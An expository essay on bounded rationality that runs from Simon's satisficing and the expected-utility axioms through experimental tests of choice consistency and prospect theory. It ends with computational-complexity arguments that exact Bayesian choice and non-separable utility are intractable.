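# Bounded Rationality and the Structured Errors of Real Agents

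## The ideal of rational choice and Simon's alternative

Bounded rationality is the study of how people, animals, firms and machines choose when they have limited information, time and computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, and it now covers a family of theories in economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy. These theories all start from a textbook ideal of perfect rationality that no real agent meets, but they disagree about whether falling short of it is simply error or sensible behaviour by an agent that cannot do better. The answer matters for predicting behaviour and for inferring goals from it, because both are easier when mistakes follow a pattern.

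### Expected utility

The ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values it puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins €20 on heads and loses €10 on tails. For an agent that values money at face value, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5, so the agent prefers it to not betting, which is worth €0. If the coin is biased so that the bet loses two times in three, the average falls to zero and the agent is indifferent. Utility need not be proportional to money. Another agent might assign a utility of −30 to losing €10 and +20 to winning €20. The fair bet then has an expected utility of −5, and this agent declines it. Both agents are rational in the textbook sense and differ only in how they value the outcomes.

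In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument that a rational agent should average. They derived the rule from conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out three of these conditions.

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two prospects, and its comparisons are transitive: if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then it likes P at least as much as R. Cyclic preferences expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with less than it started with.
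- **Continuity.** If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. For the first bettor above, a one-third chance of winning €20 against a two-thirds chance of losing €10 is as good as staying out. The loss-hating bettor needs a three-fifths chance of winning. Break-even points of this kind are what allow an observer to put numbers on an agent's utilities.
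- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. An agent that prefers the fair coin to the bent one should also prefer a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of playing the fair coin to a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of playing the bent one.

If an agent's preferences meet all three conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes P at least as much as Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q). Here V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where the xs are P's outcomes and the ps are their probabilities. The theorem describes the pattern of the agent's preferences and does not require the agent to do any arithmetic.

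Choices that seem to violate the axioms are not always mistakes. The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so a person who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday has not violated them. Some axioms are also less compelling than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and many later theories do without it.

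### Knowing everything that follows

The probabilities in the coin bets are given, but in most of life the agent has to supply its own. The ideal then requires its degrees of belief to obey probability theory. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, so an agent that complies must already know every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

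In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. Mathematics settles what the digit is, so the theory requires the person to be certain of it, and the only way to comply is to compute it. If the prize is €10 and the computation costs €15 in time and effort, computing the digit loses €5, while a blind guess, with one chance in ten of being right, is worth €1. The sensible bettor therefore guesses, but violates the theory by treating the ten digits as equally likely. Savage thought such departures inevitable and some of them "even laudable". He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

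Later writers tried several solutions. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and holds back part of the information, so that the bettor can be coherently unsure about what the accomplice knows rather than about the digit itself. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane instead kept the classical standard and devised an index of how far an incoherent agent departs from it, which is closer to what someone studying error needs.

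Even simple consistency is out of reach on a modest scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who considered a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. A full check for contradictions would run to about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases and take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

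### Simon's alternative

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his interest in the problem to a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's recreation programme, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on playground maintenance and how much on play supervision. The economics books Simon had read implied that they should shift money between the two until the last dollar brought the same return in each. They couldn't do this because nobody could measure how spending affected results, and the two administrators pictured a playground differently. One saw a green space in a crowded city and the other a place where children play under adult guidance, so each judged the budget by the part of the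 goal he could observe.

Twenty years later, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out what the classical models require of a chooser. The chooser must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank these values consistently, and know either the outcome of each option or the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations, or could perform them, when a choice is at all complex. He admitted that his own proposals rested on common experience and "casual empiricism", since psychology had little better to offer at the time.

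Simon proposed a simple alternative, which he named satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the standard that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. His main illustration was the sale of a house. Suppose the seller considers anything above $15,000 satisfactory, and offers of $14,000, $16,000 and $20,000 would arrive on three successive days. The seller refuses the first, accepts the second and never learns of the third. The seller makes one comparison per offer and needs no probabilities.

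Simon's first reply to the objection that a rational person would prefer $20,000 to $16,000 was that the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes, and so does not face the two side by side. In an appendix, he worked out what an ideal seller would do. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offers and acting optimally afterwards. It can be calculated by working backwards from the last day.

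For example, a seller might receive one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and have to accept the third day's offer if they have not already sold.

1. Reaching the third day is worth the average offer, $15,000.
2. On the second day the seller should therefore accept $16,000 or $20,000. Half the time this brings $18,000 on average, and half the time the seller waits for $15,000, so reaching the second day is worth $16,500.
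3. On the first day only $20,000 is good enough, and the sale as a whole is worth $17,375.

A satisficer with a fixed standard of $15,000 can expect $17,250. The $125 difference comes entirely from accepting $16,000 on the first day, when waiting is worth $16,500.

In Simon's account, the ideal seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of offers in every later period to save that $125. A seller without it can use what he called "a more bumbling kind of rationality." This seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. In general, aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which also keeps the search from continuing forever.

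Economists soon drew the idea back into the classical framework. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, a buyer looks for a better price until the cost of one more search equals its expected return. On this view, which much of economics still takes, a bounded agent is a maximizer once one counts all its costs. Simon granted that adaptive aspiration levels might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as an optimal search. But he objected that a person who cannot solve the original problem cannot estimate the marginal costs and returns of searching either. This seems right for someone selling a first house in an unfamiliar town, but it is a weaker objection for a dealer who sells hundreds and can learn the distribution of offers.

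### The agent and its environment

To predict a choice from the satisficing rule, one also has to know which options come up and in what order. Offers on a house arrive in a definite sequence, so the rule determines which one the seller accepts. A chess player who takes the first winning move that comes to mind follows the same rule, but, as Simon conceded, no theory of the time could predict the order in which players examine moves. In a suitable setting, the rule can also greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

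Simon later compared rationality to a pair of scissors, with the agent's cognitive limits as one blade and the structure of the task environment as the other. A theory that includes only one of them explains little. His 1956 sequel to the 1955 paper examined the environment. The later idea of ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and its setting, grew out of this side of his work. Simon did not always give the two blades equal weight. In *A double-edged metaphor*, Petracca distinguishes three versions of bounded rationality in his work: the adaptive one for which he is known, one driven by cognition and one driven by the environment.

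Some features of an agent's body can be treated as part of its environment. An animal's top speed, for example, is as fixed as the terrain when the animal chooses what to do. Simon thought that limits on computation could be treated the same way.

### A kind of rationality or a theory of error

Much confusion about bounded rationality comes from mixing normative, descriptive and prescriptive claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to distinguish them. The axioms for the natural numbers are a normative standard for judging whether a sum is right, and a child who adds badly doesn't refute them. How children actually add is a descriptive matter. A good school curriculum is prescriptive. It combines the standard with facts about what children can learn, so it doesn't teach six-year-olds by reciting the axioms, and it differs from a curriculum for adults even though the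 right answers are the same.

Claims about the house sale can be divided the same way. The claim that the best acceptance price equals the value of waiting is normative. The claim that sellers take the first offer above their aspiration level is descriptive, and could be false. The advice that sellers who don't know the market should start high and come down is prescriptive.

The same theory can pass for an account of rationality or an account of error, depending on the standard used to judge a choice. The seller who takes $16,000 on the first day has made a mistake by the standard of someone who knows the distribution of offers, but may have made none given what that seller knew and could calculate. The economist Gary Becker used only the first standard and called any deviation from utility maximization irrational; Simon remarked that Becker's "irrationality" was his own "bounded rationality".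 Simon had first defined bounded rationality negatively, as whatever falls short of omniscience, and developed search and satisficing to give it positive content. An essay on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, goes further and argues that researchers who see deviations from utility maximization as human foibles may be holding people to the wrong standard. It recommends bounded optimality, where the standard is the best program a given machine could run rather than the best action.

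Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's limits change the standard of rationality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, defenders of the ideal compare it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. They state the simple case first, then judge real agents by how closely they approach it. Critics reply that physicists later add friction, whereas philosophers often treat their results about ideal agents as final. Predicting behaviour does not require settling this dispute, because the classical ideal works well enough as a fixed point from which to measure, and calling a departure from it an error need not imply blame. A standard that varies with the agent's limits also carries a risk, because a theorist with enough freedom in choosing the limits can make almost any behaviour count as optimal.

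### The thesis, and how it could fail

The thesis is that real agents are neither fully rational nor arbitrary, and that limited resources and selection produce the pattern in their errors. Resources include time, information, memory and computation. Selection is any process, such as evolution, markets, learning or training, that keeps or copies some agents, rules or parameters and discards others according to results. Limits restrict which decision rules an agent can run, and selection influences which of those it ends up with. Simon touched on this connection in a 1955 footnote, suggesting that one might also judge an organism's rationality by the survival value of its choice mechanism.

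The thesis depends mainly on the claim that errors have a pattern, which would be empty if any mistake could count in its favour after the fact. A departure from the ideal therefore counts as a structured error when one can predict it from the task and the agent better than random noise would allow. To test for structure, an investigator states the ideal in advance, including the agent's presumed goals and information, and predicts where the errors will fall. The investigator then compares these predictions with those of a noise model that has the same overall error rate but no information about where errors fall, using choices that were not used to build either model. If the structured model predicts no better, the errors are unstructured as far as that model can show. If no such model does better across many tasks and agents, the thesis is false.

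The satisficing seller passes such a test easily. On the first day, this seller errs one time in four, always by accepting $16,000. A noise model with the same error rate spreads its errors evenly over the four possible offers, sometimes rejecting $20,000 and sometimes accepting $10,000. Under that model, the chance that ten errors in a row all involve the $16,000 offer is about one in a million.

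Real evidence is rarely so clean, but it can have the same form. In a 1958 study by DeWitt Dearborn and Simon, executives read a description of a company and named its main problem. Those from sales and accounting named a sales problem, while those from manufacturing named a problem of internal organization. An observer who knew only an executive's department could have made a fair guess at the answer. The study is better as an illustration than as proof, because it used data that happened to be available and Simon called research on decisions inside organizations "grossly undercultivated".

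Finding a pattern in behavior does not establish its cause. Becker showed in 1962 that demand curves slope downward under a wide variety of decision rules, including irrational ones, because a price rise reduces what people can afford whatever rule they follow. A regularity in market data may therefore reflect only people's opportunities, not how they choose. To attribute an error to limited resources, one has to vary the resources. If the seller's first-day mistake has this cause, it should become rarer when the seller is given the distribution of offers and time to calculate. To attribute an error to selection, one has to compare agents with different histories of reward, or follow a population as rules that produce poor results drop out. An error that stays the same under all these changes may still be predictable, but it has some other cause.

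## Evidence that human choices lie between perfect consistency and chance

To measure how close people come to perfect consistency, researchers need one benchmark for perfect consistency and another for chance. The first is easier to set, because an agent whose preferences contain no cycles cannot fall victim to a money pump. A benchmark for chance is harder to set because there are many ways to choose at random.

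### How often chance produces consistency

The simplest random agent flips a coin to decide which item it prefers in each pair. *Most Minds are Irrational*, an online essay, calculates how often such an agent would be consistent. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k items, and each preference can go either way, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. A set has no cycles only if it matches a ranking of all the items from best to worst, and there are k! such rankings. With three items, six of the eight sets are rankings and the other two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). The consistent share falls quickly as the number of items grows.

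| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about one in ten million |

The count assumes that the agent strictly prefers one item in every pair, so it is never indifferent or unable to compare. It also treats every set of preferences as equally likely. The essay's author doubts that this means much, because nobody would believe a person who claimed to prefer an apple to $1,000,000, so real preferences are not equally likely to go either way. The result also depends on counting pairwise preferences. If the author had started from rankings instead, every agent would have been consistent by definition.

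The author finds chess more persuasive because nobody can assume perfect play in a game too large to solve. Claude Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns. If only one of the 30 is best each time, a player who picks among them at random has about an 8 in 10⁶⁰ chance of finding the best move every time. But this count doesn't distinguish a grandmaster from a random mover, because neither plays perfectly. A commenter on the essay grants that a strong but imperfect player is still partly rational. A useful measure of real people must allow for degrees of rationality and compare their choices with random choices from the same options.

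### Budget choices scored against random choosers

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment that meets both requirements. They recruited 1,182 adults from an internet panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the subject divided an allowance between a blue and a red account by picking a point on a straight line on a graph. The line's slope, which changed from round to round, set the price of red points in terms of blue ones. After each choice, the computer selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, one randomly selected round paid €0.25 a point.

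A subject who picks one split when another was available reveals a preference for the first. Suppose that in one round the line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red points, and the subject picks 20 blue and 40 red. In a later round it runs from 50 blue to 100 red, and the subject picks 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, the split chosen in the other round would have used only 80% of the budget. The subject has therefore chosen each split over the other when the other would have left points to spare, so no utility function on which more points are better fits both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of budget choices with no contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them, always fits some utility function.

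Afriat also devised the score that Choi and colleagues mainly use. It is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget and leave no contradictions. A consistent subject scores 1, and the subject in the example scores 0.8. The Dutch subjects averaged 0.881. The researchers also simulated 25,000 subjects who picked points at random on lines generated in the same way, and these averaged 0.659. The average real subject was therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to full consistency. More than half of the real subjects scored above 0.925, a level that only about 5% of the random choosers reached. Every random chooser made at least one contradiction, while 22.8% of the real subjects made none. A second measure is the size of the largest set of a subject's choices that contains no contradiction, which averaged 22.4 of the 25 for the real subjects.

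Someone can score high and still choose badly. A subject who puts every point in the blue account, even when blue points are expensive, is perfectly consistent. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues combined each subject's choices with their mirror images, in which blue and red are swapped. The two accounts are equally likely to pay, so a sensible subject has no reason to treat them differently. The choice of 20 blue and 40 red in the example fails this check by itself, because its mirror image is the second choice in that example, which contradicts it. For the same budget, the subject could have had 40 blue and 30 red, which pays 40 or 30 instead of 40 or 20. With the mirror images included, the average score fell to 0.733. Random choosers would also score lower on this stricter test, so that figure is not comparable with 0.659.

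Consistency scores averaged 0.920 among subjects under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 or over, and subjects with more education scored higher. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, after adjustment for income, education and family circumstances. The main estimate, based on 517 households, suggests that the score reflects more than skill at using a computer mouse, though it does not establish that consistency makes people richer.

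Choi and colleagues list several possible causes of inconsistency, including slips and miscalculations, simple rules that save effort, and preferences that shift between rounds. They add that simple rules can also make a subject consistent, if the subject follows one throughout, without the subject having worked out what is best.

### The dispute over cyclic preferences

Psychologists had long regarded violations of transitivity as common and irrational, and a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky became a standard reference for this view. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged it in 2011. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that the experiments commonly confused inconsistency at a single moment, which the axioms forbid, with a change of mind between moments, which the axioms allow.

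Suppose a person ranks three items in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. The person's ranking is consistent at every moment. Over many trials, though, the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three, so the majority choices form a cycle.

The sum of the three rates helps to distinguish this person from someone whose preferences really are cyclic. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so no mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2. Someone who has cyclic preferences and seldom slips will have a sum close to 3. The distinction also matters for prediction, because a true cycle would repeat in every session, while the choices of someone who keeps changing their mind would vary between sessions.

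Even a real cycle may be reasonable. Tversky thought that a method that violates transitivity might prove better once one counts the difficulty of evaluating the options. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in 2014 that a foraging animal that gets the most food over time may choose intransitively, because the food options in front of it can indicate which others will soon appear or disappear.

### Prospect theory

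A consistency score measures how far choices depart from the ideal, but not in which direction. The best-known account of the direction is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It keeps expected utility's weighted sum but changes both the values and the weights.

The values attach to gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what the person has now, rather than to total wealth. With the 1992 estimates, which *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) repeats, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each additional dollar gained or lost matter a little less. The factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion. A person who has these values and gives both sides of a coin equal weight will risk losing $100 on a flip only if they could win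 at least $251.

In place of each probability p, the theory uses a decision weight w(p), which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In the 1992 data, the switch from one to the other comes at about one-third. Later researchers often use the form

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where γ sets how curved the function is and δ how high it lies. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, applied the theory to the sums of money that people regard as equal in value to a lottery. Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had each valued the same 50 lotteries. Their estimates were δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, with an exponent of 0.8 for gains.

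With these estimates, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.995), or about 8%. A 1% chance of winning €100 is worth about €4.45 to the typical student, more than four times its average payout. A 99% chance gets a weight of only 90%, and a 99% chance of €100 is worth about €88. The theory can therefore explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and pays a lot to turn a near-certainty into a certainty.

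The curve also violates the independence condition. By the Zurich estimates, a person values an 80% chance of €400 at only €230, so they prefer €300 for certain. Dividing both chances by four reverses the preference, because a 20% chance of €400 is worth €93 to them and a 25% chance of €300 only €78. Under independence the order should not change, since dividing by four mixes each prospect with the same three-quarters chance of nothing. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) names the Allais paradox and the certainty effect as two famous violations that a curved weighting function can generate.

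Loss aversion has held up less well than some other parts of the theory. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer found loss aversion, but with a mean factor of 1.97 and a median of 1.69 instead of 2.25. At the median, the coin flip above would need to offer about $182 rather than $251. Eldad Yechiam and colleagues report experiments in which people's choices show no loss aversion, both in single decisions with small stakes and when gains and losses come in a long series. They accept that a loss may feel worse than an equal gain, but deny that the feeling always changes what people choose.

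How people weight probabilities depends on how they learn them. In a 2004 study by Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, the distortion seemed to disappear when people sampled outcomes themselves instead of reading a description of the odds. Researchers disagree about whether the distortion is an error. Peter Wakker has suggested that people may know the true probability and still prefer to act as if it were different. It is also unclear whether the patterns reflect attitudes to risk or only the difficulty of evaluating gambles. But a distortion that depends on how people learn the odds is easier to predict than random error.

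### How much of the pattern a theory captures

People give different answers to the same question, so even a perfect theory of the average person will make errors. A raw error rate therefore reveals little about whether a better theory is possible. Fudenberg and colleagues address this with a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

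A model scores 0% if it does no better than a naive rule and 100% if it captures everything predictable from the available information. The researchers estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table that predicts, for each of the 50 lotteries, the average answer other students gave. They build both the lookup table and the model on nine-tenths of the data, test them on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until each tenth has served as the test. The table below gives the results for three tasks, with squared errors for lotteries and coin flips and the share of wrong predictions for games.

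| Task | Naive error | Model error | Lowest possible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games in which no action is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with a much larger joint payoff outside the model's predictions | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one action far better against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
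| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | about 0.249 | about 0.244 | 14% |

For lotteries, the naive rule is to answer with the expected payout, as an agent that values money at face value would. Prospect theory therefore captures 92% of the students' predictable departures from that ideal. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary expected utility captured only 11%, compared with 95% for prospect theory. Both figures are rough because that version did not convert utilities back into money, but that omission does not account for so large a gap. A single utility curve cannot explain why people overvalue a 1% chance of a prize and undervalue a 99% chance of the same prize.

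A model can have high completeness and still predict individuals poorly. No rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities could bring the error below 65.58, which is almost two-thirds of the naive error. To do better, a model would need information about the person, such as their answers to other lotteries or how long they took to respond.

The games were new to the players, and each player chose among three actions without knowing what the opponent would do. The model assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Some pick at random, others choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others reply to a mixture of the simpler types. In every game, the action the model predicted as most likely was the best reply to a random opponent. In one game from the set, the first action pays 40, 10 or 70 depending on the opponent's choice, the second pays 20, 80 or 0, and the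 third pays 30, 100 or 60. The model predicts the third because it has the highest average payoff. But if neither player randomizes, the only outcome from which neither would want to deviate is both choosing the first. The model does very well when one action has a clearly higher average payoff, but in the other two sets it misses about a third of the predictable variation.

The coin-flip task is closer to pure chance. People tried to write random strings of eight heads or tails, and the researchers predicted the last entry from the first seven. A model that assumes people expect streaks to reverse reduced the prediction error by only 0.0008, and even the best possible rule would reduce it by about 0.006. Most of what people wrote was unpredictable from the earlier entries, and the model missed most of the small pattern that existed.

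Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that a theory's fit to the actual data means little if the theory is flexible enough to approximate most patterns of behaviour. They therefore also measure restrictiveness, which is how badly a theory fits behaviour that could have occurred but that nobody has observed. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds an apparent trade-off between restrictiveness and fit to the actual data.

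Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested prospect theory more severely on the Zurich data. She drew its parameters from a distribution based on a 2025 meta-analysis of earlier estimates, instead of choosing those that fit the students best. The formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but the published parameter values ruled out most of what the formulas allowed. For lotteries over gains, rules drawn in this way kept 66% of the completeness that prospect theory achieves when fitted to the students. A rival theory, in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3%. Expected utility kept 85%, but its fitted completeness was much lower to begin with. About a third of prospect theory's success on these lotteries thus came from fitting this sample, and someone could have achieved the rest from the literature without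 seeing the students' answers. The published values worked less well for losses than for gains.

The lotteries were also simple, with only two outcomes each. Peysakhovich and Naecker found that prospect theory nearly matched machine-learning methods on a set of lotteries with three outcomes, but Bernheim and Sprenger's 2020 work implies that it will not do so on all lotteries of this kind.

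## Why exact rationality is too costly to compute

People may depart from expected utility because the number of calculations it requires grows too fast for anyone to complete them. An agent with a complete set of beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has each of 30 diseases and symptoms, needs a probability for every combination of answers. A table of these probabilities, called a joint distribution, has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, and each further question doubles that number. The number of cases soon exceeds what any computer could work through, as it does in Cherniak's check of 140 beliefs for contradictions.

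The agent doesn't have to store the whole table. If the answers are independent of one another, 30 probabilities determine all billion entries. If each answer depends directly on at most two others, 120 are enough. But calculating with this shorter description can still take a long time. To find the probability of one disease given three symptoms, the obvious method adds up more than a hundred million entries, covering every combination of the other answers. Whether a shortcut always exists is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how running time grows with the size of a problem.

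### What NP-hardness means

Complexity theorists distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

Boolean satisfiability, the standard example of a hard problem, resembles planning a dinner. The host has conditions such as "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or invite Carla", and a guest list meets a condition if it satisfies at least one part. The host can check a proposed list quickly by reading through the conditions, but finding a list that meets all of them may be very slow. Thirty possible guests give about a billion lists, and no known method always finishes in polynomial time.

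In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook showed that a polynomial-time method for this puzzle would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem with this property is called NP-hard. Researchers can prove that another problem is NP-hard by finding a quick way to translate any dinner puzzle into it, so that its solution gives the guest list. They have linked hundreds of problems in this way, including the search for short routes through many cities.

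The conjecture that these problems have no fast solution is known as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved it, but *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) reports that 88% of the theoretical computer scientists who answered a 2018 poll believed it. The main evidence for it is that decades of attempts to find fast solutions to problems of great commercial value have failed.

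### Updating beliefs on evidence

The ideal agent responds to evidence by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asked whether a fast method can choose well on this basis when the agent knows how the evidence arises but has no table of probabilities. For example, an investor may understand how a firm's condition, bookkeeping, managers and auditors together produce a published report, but still has to work out how likely this particular report would be if the firm were sound.

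A simple version of Liu's construction shows how hard this can be. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the agent earns €2 for naming its condition correctly and €1 for getting it wrong. A machine picks a guest list at random for some dinner puzzle. If the list breaks any condition, a lamp comes on with a probability of 40% for a sound firm and 60% for an unsound one. If the list meets every condition, the two probabilities swap. The agent knows the puzzle and sees the lamp come on, but does not see the list. If z is the share of all possible lists that solve the puzzle, then

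P(sound | lamp on) = 0.4 + 0.2z.

The right answer is therefore "sound" if z is above one half and "unsound" if it is below. An agent that always answers correctly can tell whether most guest lists work, and this problem is at least as hard as finding one list that works. With 30 guests, the number of working lists may exceed half of all possible lists by just one. The probability that the firm is sound is then only about two parts in ten billion above 50%.

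Liu proves that the same difficulty arises in every decision problem with a fixed, finite set of states and actions, unless one action is best in every state. Liu assumes that no polynomial-time method can solve the majority problem, which is true if P ≠ NP. A large number of possible observations does not cause the difficulty, since the lamp can only be on or off.

Settling for an approximately right answer may not make the problem easy to compute. In the example, an agent that always answers "sound" secures at least half the best payoff without looking at the lamp, because it earns at least €1 and the best possible answer earns at most €2. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a larger share, even 51%, for every such machine and every observation. In the hard cases, the lamp comes on when the firm is sound and the random list solves one puzzle, or when the firm is unsound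 and the list solves another. If only one of the puzzles has a solution, the firm's condition follows with certainty from the lit lamp, but only someone who knows which puzzle is solvable can work it out.

Settling for good results on average over observations helps only under further conditions. An agent that ignores the lamp earns €1.50 on average, or 75% of what it would earn if it knew the firm's condition. Liu shows that no fast method can guarantee a larger share of the best attainable average for all such machines, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP but widely believed. If the number of different observations is small, the agent can simulate the machine many times under each hypothesis and count how often each observation comes up, which gives a good average result with high probability.

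No fast procedure can approximate Bayes' rule well on every problem, so anyone who claims that minds are approximately Bayesian has to specify the problems on which the approximation is good.

### Deciding one thing at a time

Camara derives a specific pattern of behaviour from the same kind of limit. The agent in his model faces many decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of n assets, and cares about the whole list of results x₁, …, xₙ. Camara makes the following assumptions.

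- The agent can choose from any pair of lotteries, and from any menu on which its pick in one decision leaves its options in the others unchanged.
- Its choices maximize expected utility for some continuous utility function.
- A computer program could make all these choices in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of a plain description of the menu.
- Swapping the labels of the decisions makes no difference. This suits an investor who doesn't care which asset a euro comes from, but not a shopper choosing apples and coats.
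- P ≠ NP.

The program in the third assumption can be anything written in an ordinary programming language, so Camara does not rely on a detailed theory of the brain. If someone could make the choices he classes as intractable, others could use those choices to solve famous hard problems.

He proves from these assumptions that the utility function must be a sum of separate parts, u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ). An agent with such a function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Thirty decisions with two options each take only 60 entries to describe but allow about a billion combinations, and an agent who brackets narrowly makes just 30 comparisons instead of searching through them all.

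One of Camara's examples shows why choosing is harder when utility is not a sum. An agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is 1 if at least one piece arrives and 0 otherwise. Delivery of two fruits depends on a single coin toss, and for each fruit the agent chooses a contract that delivers on heads or one that delivers on tails. One contract of each kind guarantees a fruit, while two of the same kind deliver only half the time. Each contract on its own has a 50% chance of delivering, so a bracketing agent, which considers each choice separately, cannot tell the good combinations from the bad ones.

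With more fruits and more events, the choice turns into a hard puzzle.

1. Take a list of conditions, each with two parts, such as "a or not b". Replace the coin with a draw that picks one of the conditions, all equally likely.
2. Assign one fruit to each letter. Its "true" contract delivers when the draw picks a condition that the letter's being true would satisfy. Its "false" contract delivers when the draw picks a condition that the letter's being false would satisfy.
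3. The agent then gets a fruit exactly when its choices satisfy the condition that the draw picks. Its expected utility is the share of conditions that its choices satisfy.

Suppose the conditions are "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b". Choosing "true" for both letters delivers a fruit in all three cases, while any other pair of contracts delivers one in only two. In general, the best set of contracts satisfies as many conditions as possible, and finding it is NP-hard even though each condition has only two parts. If a program could always choose the best contracts in polynomial time, P would therefore equal NP.

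Camara extends the argument to every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate terms, one for each result. Any such function has two amounts a and b for which u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) differs from u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …), where the dots stand for the same other results in all four terms. The value of one result then depends on another, which is enough to encode a problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible, or as few.

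Under the theorem, an investor who cares only about total income and meets all the assumptions must value every euro equally, and so be indifferent to risk. Suppose instead that an investor's utility is the square root of total income. With a = 1, b = 0 and no other income, the two sums are about 1.41 and 2, so no fast program can make this investor's choices from every menu. An investor who dislikes risk must either violate the axioms somewhere or value the income from each asset separately, as if euros from different assets were not interchangeable.

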